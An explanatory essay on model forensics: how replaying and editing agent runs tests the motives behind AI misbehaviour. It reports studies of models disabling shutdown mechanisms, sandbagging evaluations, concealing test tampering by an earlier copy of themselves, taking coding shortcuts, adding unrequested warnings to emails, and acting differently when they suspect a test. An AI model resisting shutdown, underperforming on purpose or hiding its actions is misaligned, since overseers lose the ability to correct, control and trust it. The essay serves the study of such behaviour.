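A correction that does better than its placebo shows that the failure was still avoidable at that step and that this particular change made success more likely. That may be all a developer needs to decide where to add a check or an instruction. For example, *Repair or Resample?* tested a targeted method that looked for symptoms such as repeated actions or ignored constraints, then restarted the agents at the suspicious step with an instruction to fix the problem. A single attempt repaired 20.15% of failures, compared with 3.73% for an intervention at a random step and 1.31% for one at the last step. The random and last-step interventions included no information about the symptoms, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of choosing the right step from that of giving better instructions. But the combination clearly worked better than restarting the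 task three times.

Showing that the original step caused the failure requires further tests. For the agent that skipped the refund policy, an investigator could restart the run at step 5 and have the agent read either the policy or an unrelated document of similar length. If only the policy helps, the improvement comes from its content and not from the interruption. The investigator could then replay successful runs in which the agent read the policy, this time removing the policy from its context, and compare them with placebo replays that leave it in. If the agent pays the wrong amounts without the policy, the missing policy is a good explanation for the original error. If it still pays the right amounts, it can evidently manage without the policy, and reading the policy may have corrected some other mistake.

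## What dependence on an input says about motive

A replay can show that an agent's behaviour depended on part of its input, but investigators often want to know why the agent responded to that part as it did. Suppose deleting the planted instruction lowers the refund rate from 80% to 30%. The agent may obey any instruction it finds in a customer's message, or it may have mistaken this one for a rule from the shop. Labelling the shop's rules more clearly would fix only the second problem. Motive matters more when an agent disables the software that monitors it, because the developer has to know whether the agent misunderstood its instructions or knowingly acted against them.

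### From an edit to a motive

A motive, in this context, is a simple factor that helps to predict what an agent will do in many different situations. It need not involve feelings. The argument from a replay to a motive usually has five steps, where F is something in the agent's input and M is the proposed motive:

1. The edit removed F and changed nothing else.
2. The behaviour then changed by more than the noise floor.
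3. So the behaviour depended on F.
4. Motive M predicts this change, and the rival explanations do not.
5. So the agent acted from motive M.

Running more replays strengthens step 2 but does nothing for steps 1 and 4. Deleting the planted instruction, for example, also shortens the message and removes a sign that the customer is dishonest. Step 4 depends on how well each explanation predicted the result:

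$$\frac{P(M \mid D)}{P(R \mid D)} = \frac{P(D \mid M)}{P(D \mid R)} \times \frac{P(M)}{P(R)}$$

Here $D$ is the observed change in behaviour and $R$ is a rival explanation. If both explanations gave the change a 90% chance, the middle fraction is 1 and the result favours neither. If $M$ gave it a 90% chance and $R$ gave it 10%, the odds of $M$ against $R$ are multiplied by nine. A generally obedient agent and one that mistook the instruction's source would both issue fewer refunds once the instruction is deleted, so the deletion can't distinguish the two explanations. An auditor could instead keep the instruction and label it as written by the customer. The refund rate should then fall if the agent had mistaken the source, but not if it obeys customers anyway.

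### A shutdown in the middle of a task

A dispute about agents that resist shutdown depends on both of these steps. Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies risks from AI agents, gave models a series of simple maths problems and had them run a command to get each new one. Partway through, a message warned that running the command again would shut down the computer. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) reports more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models. Several models, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes disabled the shutdown mechanism and continued with the problems. Some did so in up to 97% of trials even though the prompt explicitly told them not to interfere.

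Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes a similar experiment, mainly with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The table combines its results with Palisade's rates for three other models, which Thorstad reports in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026). Thorstad gives only a range for the top row, and gives rates for the stronger instructions only for Grok 4.

| What the prompt said about shutdown | GPT-5 | o3 | Grok 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
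|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 88–95% | 88–95% | 88–95% | 93% |
| Allow it | 0% | 2% | 72% | 16% |
| Allow it even if this interferes with the task | – | – | 67% | – |
| It takes priority over all other instructions | – | – | 2% | 0% |

The Gemini column uses a stricter measure. Palisade counted only successful sabotage, while Google DeepMind's researchers counted any response other than immediately executing the command, including harmless attempts to save work.

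They attribute the resistance to ambiguous instructions. The user had asked the model both to solve the problems and to accept the shutdown, but had not made clear which mattered more. Gemini's written reasoning supports this. Whenever the model failed to comply after an advance warning, it wrote that it had to complete its task or save its progress.

The researchers ran two further experiments to test for a survival drive. In one, they kept the priority instruction but added that the model would be wiped and replaced. In the other, they removed the priority instruction and asked for the shutdown only after the model had submitted its answers. Gemini complied in all 1,000 runs of each, so its true rate of resistance in these conditions is probably below 0.4%. Two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, complied in all 500 runs of each.

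Palisade's researchers replied that they had never claimed the models had a survival drive, and that they too thought the models were largely trying to finish the task. They added that some models had still resisted when shutdown was given priority. Google DeepMind did not test Grok 4, which resisted in 2% of Palisade's trials even under the strongest instruction. When Palisade repeated the experiment with a robot, explicit instructions again reduced but did not eliminate resistance in simulated trials.

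The exact wording and position of the instruction matter too. Google DeepMind tried Palisade's clarified prompts in its own environment and found them less effective than the prompts it had written itself. Models obeyed the instruction less often in the system prompt, where developers put their standing instructions, than in the user's message. This is the opposite of what developers intend, and it may explain how Schlatter and colleagues got a rate as high as 97%.

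### What the clarification changed

Google DeepMind's clarification stated a priority and also told the model to keep executing the command, because Gemini sometimes stopped calling tools altogether, apparently believing that this was how to accept a shutdown. Such runs counted as resistance under the strict measure, so some of the improvement from 84% to 100% compliance may have come from telling the model how to comply. Testing each sentence alone, both together, and neither would show how much each contributed.

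A clear order can also override a preference without removing it. Thorstad gives the example of a dog that drops something disgusting when told to, although it would rather eat it. Full compliance therefore rules out only a survival drive strong enough to make the agent disobey. The Google DeepMind researchers accept that a mild preference for survival could remain, but think this environment is too sensitive to wording to measure it.

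In an earlier experiment, Palisade warned models that they would never run again after the shutdown, and resistance increased substantially in every model it tested. The increase could reflect a survival drive, but it could also reflect a drive to complete tasks, because a model that never runs again can't finish its task later. Palisade also thought the models had probably recognised the warning as fiction.

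In the comments on the Google DeepMind post, one reader objected to "ambiguity" as the explanation, because the model had worked out that it could not complete its task if someone turned it off. Theorists have long predicted this reasoning, since staying on is useful for almost any goal, and a prompt that suppresses it in one situation may not suppress it in others. Another commenter replied that resisting shutdown to finish a current task is different from a general tendency towards self-preservation acquired in training, and that the experiments gave no evidence of such a tendency.

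Shutting a model down after its last answer does not settle this disagreement, because under either account a model with nothing left to do has no reason to stay on. A better test would give an agent a continuing responsibility, such as handling a shop's refunds every day, and ask it to shut down between tasks. If it resisted, an unfinished task could not be the reason.

How much an agent's motive matters depends on the decision. A company whose agent can edit its own shutdown script should move the script out of the agent's reach, whether the agent wants to survive or only to finish its work. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, distinguish evidence that a behaviour occurs, that it has harmful effects, and that a particular cause produces it. They cite the shutdown study as an example of missing controls for simpler explanations. They also answer the objection that waiting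 for strong evidence can delay action on a serious risk, saying that people may act on weak evidence as long as they don't present it as strong.

### Separating edits that come in a bundle

Gerson and Aditya examined a test in which models seemed to score badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. According to the documentation, any model scoring above 50% in arithmetic would not be deployed and would have knowledge removed. DeepSeek R1 scored 50% or less in about 60% of runs, although it could answer nearly every question correctly. In its reasoning, it often quoted a sentence about wanting to determine whether the model could be deployed, and took this to mean that the user wanted a low score.

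In one edited version, Gerson and Aditya deleted that sentence, lengthened the documentation and moved the section on the consequences of a high score to a change log at the bottom. They added a note there that the section had been moved so that models would not see it, but that the policy still applied. Sandbagging fell to 4.2% in R1 and from 31.6% to 0% in OpenAI's o3. They conclude that confusion about the user's wishes fully explains the sandbagging.

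But the edit also made the consequences much easier to overlook. A model trying to avoid having its knowledge removed might also have stopped sandbagging, because it no longer noticed the threat. R1's reasoning makes confusion the more likely explanation, but a replay that deleted only the misleading sentence would test this better. The three changes can be combined in $2^3 = 8$ ways, and running all eight would also show whether some changes have an effect only in combination.

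Replacing even a few words can change more than one thing. In another environment, Aditya and Gerson had models take a maths test and then report anything suspicious. A file revealed that an earlier copy of the same model had made the questions too easy, to prevent the model's use in autonomous weapons. R1 concealed this in 46.9% of runs. When the file named a human developer as the culprit, the rate fell to 7.4%, a much larger drop than in other models. Aditya and Gerson infer that R1 wanted to be consistent with its earlier self. They considered whether R1 trusted its own notes more, but it expressed doubt about the file at similar rates in both versions (12.2% and 16.6%). The edit also replaced an AI with a human, so a version in which a different AI model had tampered with the test would help to show how much it mattered that the culprit was a copy of R1.

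### The funding email

This work belongs to a field its researchers call model forensics. *Model Incrimination*, a 2026 paper, studies six environments in which agents do something suspicious. The investigators first read the model's reasoning to find possible motives, then edit the environment to test them. They can't check the answer against a known motive, so they look for agreement between independent experiments.

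The model Kimi K2 Thinking took shortcuts in a coding task in which existing errors blocked it from saving its work. If it was avoiding effort, it should have taken fewer shortcuts when there were fewer errors to fix, and the rate did fall smoothly as the researchers removed errors. Confusion about the instructions would not be expected to produce such a gradual change. It was harder to find out whether the model knew that the user would object. The researchers found no sign that it did, but a model that knew might still fail to hide its shortcuts, for example because it didn't realize it had the opportunity.

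In a case that Aditya and Gerson studied in detail, the agent has to improve an email asking investors for money. Among the company's files, it finds a legal review revealing that the main client uses the product to surveil an ethnic minority in Myanmar. Kimi K2.5 added a warning to the email in 65% of runs, and DeepSeek v3.2 in none. The researchers count adding the warning as whistleblowing.

| Edit | Runs with a warning |
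|---|---|
| None (email to new investors) | 65% |
| Harmless content in place of the surveillance | 0% |
| Ethical content removed | 35% |
| Statement that investors face no risk | 54% |
| Note about the automated workflow removed | 51% |
| Several factors removed together | about 3% |
| Email to the board | 88% |
| Email to a reporter | 29% |
| Email to a licence regulator | 23% |
| Email to landlords | 11% |

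Which factor has the largest measured effect depends on which edits the investigator compares and how drastic each edit is. Aditya and Gerson call ethical concern the largest single driver because removing the ethical content lowered the rate by 30 percentage points, but changing the recipient from investors to landlords lowered it by 54 points.

They interpret the differences between recipients as a wish to protect people who are about to make a financial decision. A rival explanation is that Kimi includes whatever someone would normally put in an email to that recipient, and few people would discuss a client's conduct with a landlord. The low rate for the regulator counts against this explanation, since a regulator is an obvious person to tell about legal problems. But telling the model that investors faced no risk lowered the rate by only 11 points, which is surprisingly little if protecting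 them was the main aim.

The model's explanations depended on how the researchers asked. Its notes justifying the changes mentioned protecting investors in 100% of cases, legal compliance in 97% and ethics in 84%. When it had to rank its motives, it most often ranked human rights first. Given a choice between protecting the investor, holding the company accountable and some other reason, it chose protecting the investor in all 70 runs.

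The effect of changing the country from Myanmar to Sweden depended on what else was in the files.

| Other content removed | Myanmar | Sweden |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 59% |
| Several factors | 18% | 13% |
| Also the cue that the company had misled investors | 19% | 3% |

Someone who tested the country alone would probably have dismissed it. As with any redundant causes, the country's effect became clear only when the other reasons for a warning were removed. In the last row, the odds of a warning are about 7.6 times as high for Myanmar as for Sweden, compared with 1.3 and 1.5 times in the other rows, so the larger effect is not just a result of how percentages behave near zero.

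### When the context is the explanation

These investigations assume that a motive lies behind the behaviour and that the wording of the prompt hides or reveals it, but the behaviour's sensitivity to context may be all there is to find. Kimi warned the recipient in 11% to 88% of runs, depending on who the recipient was, and there may be no further fact about whether it "really" wants to expose abuses. *Testing Scheming Drivers on Instrumental Convergence Evals* reports that phrases encouraging long-term thinking and independence had opposite effects on Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview in different prompts. This is hard to reconcile with a single stable motive that such phrases strengthen.

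A motive is still worth proposing if it correctly predicts the results of edits that nobody has tried yet. If Kimi protects people who are about to risk money, it should warn a bank considering a loan much more often than a bank that only handles the company's payroll. If such predictions keep failing, reporting only the warning rate for each context would be more accurate. A developer could still use those rates to decide where the agent needs supervision, but should not expect them to hold in a new setting.

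### Agents that recognise a test

Most experiments on motive use invented scenes, and models often notice that the scenes are invented. Palisade Research's *Help keep AI under human control* (2025) warns that behaviour becomes a less reliable sign of motivation as models get better at recognising evaluations. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment of a model because the model seemed to recognise the test.

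Google DeepMind's *Models may behave worse when eval aware* shows that models do not always behave better when they suspect a test, so test results do not necessarily give a minimum rate of misbehaviour. The study used three sets of scenarios in which Gemini could falsify data, cheat at a guessing game or blackmail someone. Gemini misbehaved less than usual when its reasoning described the scene as a trap or a safety test, but more than usual when its reasoning described the scene as a puzzle or a simulation without consequences. The study compares runs without changing what the model believed, so it does not show that the belief caused the behaviour.

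Other evidence is mixed. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Knecht and colleagues found that reasoning models' statements about being tested had little effect on their behaviour. But *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites an experiment in which inserting or removing such thoughts changed how often models acted covertly. Models may also recognise a test without mentioning it. Counting their statements about being tested therefore gives only a lower bound on their awareness, as *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) points out.

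This is a particular problem for replay when an edit makes the scene look more or less artificial. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent resists shutdown in 30% of runs it takes to be real and 5% of those it takes to be a test. If it suspects a test in 20% of runs, it resists in 25% overall. An investigator then adds a dramatic warning that the agent will be erased. This raises resistance to 50% in the runs that the agent takes to be real, but it now suspects a test in 60% of runs. The overall rate is

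$$0.4 \times 0.50 + 0.6 \times 0.05 = 0.23$$

The investigator would see a drop of two points and might conclude that the agent doesn't care about being erased.

The shutdown experiment shows how suspicion can complicate a result. Without an advance warning, Gemini failed to comply in 93% of runs, and in a third of those failures it wondered whether the shutdown message was part of the challenge. With the warning, it failed to comply in 16% of runs and wondered about this in 89% of those failures. Runs in which Gemini resisted while voicing this suspicion therefore fell from about 31% to 14% of the total, while runs in which it resisted without voicing it fell from about 62% to 2%. Google DeepMind does not report how often Gemini had the same suspicion when it complied, so these figures can't show whether the suspicion led to resistance.

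As a precaution, auditors can add an arm with an equally dramatic detail that has nothing to do with the proposed motive, such as the imminent deletion of an unrelated program. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) distinguishes suspicion caused by the task itself from suspicion caused by an unrealistic environment, such as implausible tool results. Using real tool results in both arms would reduce the second kind, but an edit to the task could still look contrived.

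Discarding runs in which the model mentions a test can bias the comparison, just as discarding aborted replays can. Aditya and Gerson excluded such runs from the funding-email study, but the excluded runs made up less than 10% of each arm, too few to change the main result.

### CHIVE: explanations tested by automated edits

Investigating one behaviour by hand takes a lot of work. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, August 2026) describes CHIVE, a system that automates the process. CHIVE collects 30 responses to each of thousands of prompts, most of them from real conversations, and an AI investigator looks for unexpected behaviour in the responses. The investigator then tries 5 to 15 edits to the prompt, collects 30 new responses for each, and proposes an explanation. A separate judge scores how well the experiments support the explanation. An investigation costs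 about one to two dollars, excluding the cost of running the model under study.

In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B had to explain a program containing the function `randomNum(max, min)`. The function picks a whole number from 0 up to but not including `max`, then adds `min`, so `randomNum(10, 2)` returns values from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9. It misstated the range in 26 of 30 responses, but in only one of 30 after the investigator renamed the inputs `a` and `b`. The names `upper` and `lower` also produced the error, while `multiplier` and `offset` suppressed it. The results of several different edits therefore fit the explanation that Gemma relied on the names instead of working through the arithmetic.

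Many such explanations are probably incomplete or partly wrong, so Karvonen and colleagues rely only on the measured effects of the edits. They count an edit as changing the behaviour if the rate moved by at least 50 percentage points, and as not changing it if the rate moved by at most 15. With 30 responses per arm, a difference between rates near 50% has a margin of error of about 25 points, so some edits in the "no change" group may have moderate effects.

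CHIVE also filters out edits that change several things at once. For Gemma, a judge rejected about one in ten of the edits that had passed the earlier filters, even though the investigator had designed them to isolate causes. The judge compares the original and edited prompts, so it would probably miss a change in how artificial the scene seems to the model.

Karvonen and colleagues then tested whether tools that look inside a model can replace such experiments. Claude Opus 4.8 read a transcript and predicted whether a given edit would change the behaviour. In some versions, it could also use one of three tools that interpret the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while processing text. None of the tools improved the predictions. Opus's score for ranking edits that mattered above those that did not, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, changed by between −0.012 and +0.004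 on Gemma, depending on the settings. The tools often detected both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but rarely the connection between them. One tool, which describes activations in words, explicitly stated a causal link for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered.

The test has limits. Where a clean edit exists, anyone who can run the model can make it and observe the result, so the tools are most needed where none exists, for example to find out whether unspoken awareness of a test influenced a decision. The tested behaviours were also fairly simple and had to occur in at least 30% of responses, and the tools might do better on more sophisticated behaviour, such as writing code to fool a grader. Karvonen and colleagues allowed only tools that read activations, because changing them would come close to running the experiment itself.

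Developers use such tools to support claims about what a model believed, for instance that it thought bypassing a permission check was legitimate. Karvonen and colleagues explain that this claim is reassuring only if the model would not have bypassed the check without that belief. The claim therefore implies a prediction about what the model would do after an edit, and they recommend treating it as suggestive until someone has tested it.

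Karvonen and colleagues also trained two models to predict how edits would affect their own behaviour. Both improved substantially, even on questions with planted hints, which were not in the training data, and came close to the accuracy of Opus. The improvement does not seem to come from introspection, because a small model trained on data about another model predicted that model's behaviour as well as the model itself did. Training models to explain their behaviour in their own words worked less well. The explanations helped weaker models predict the effects of edits but misled stronger ones, because they often contained confident, specific predictions that were wrong.
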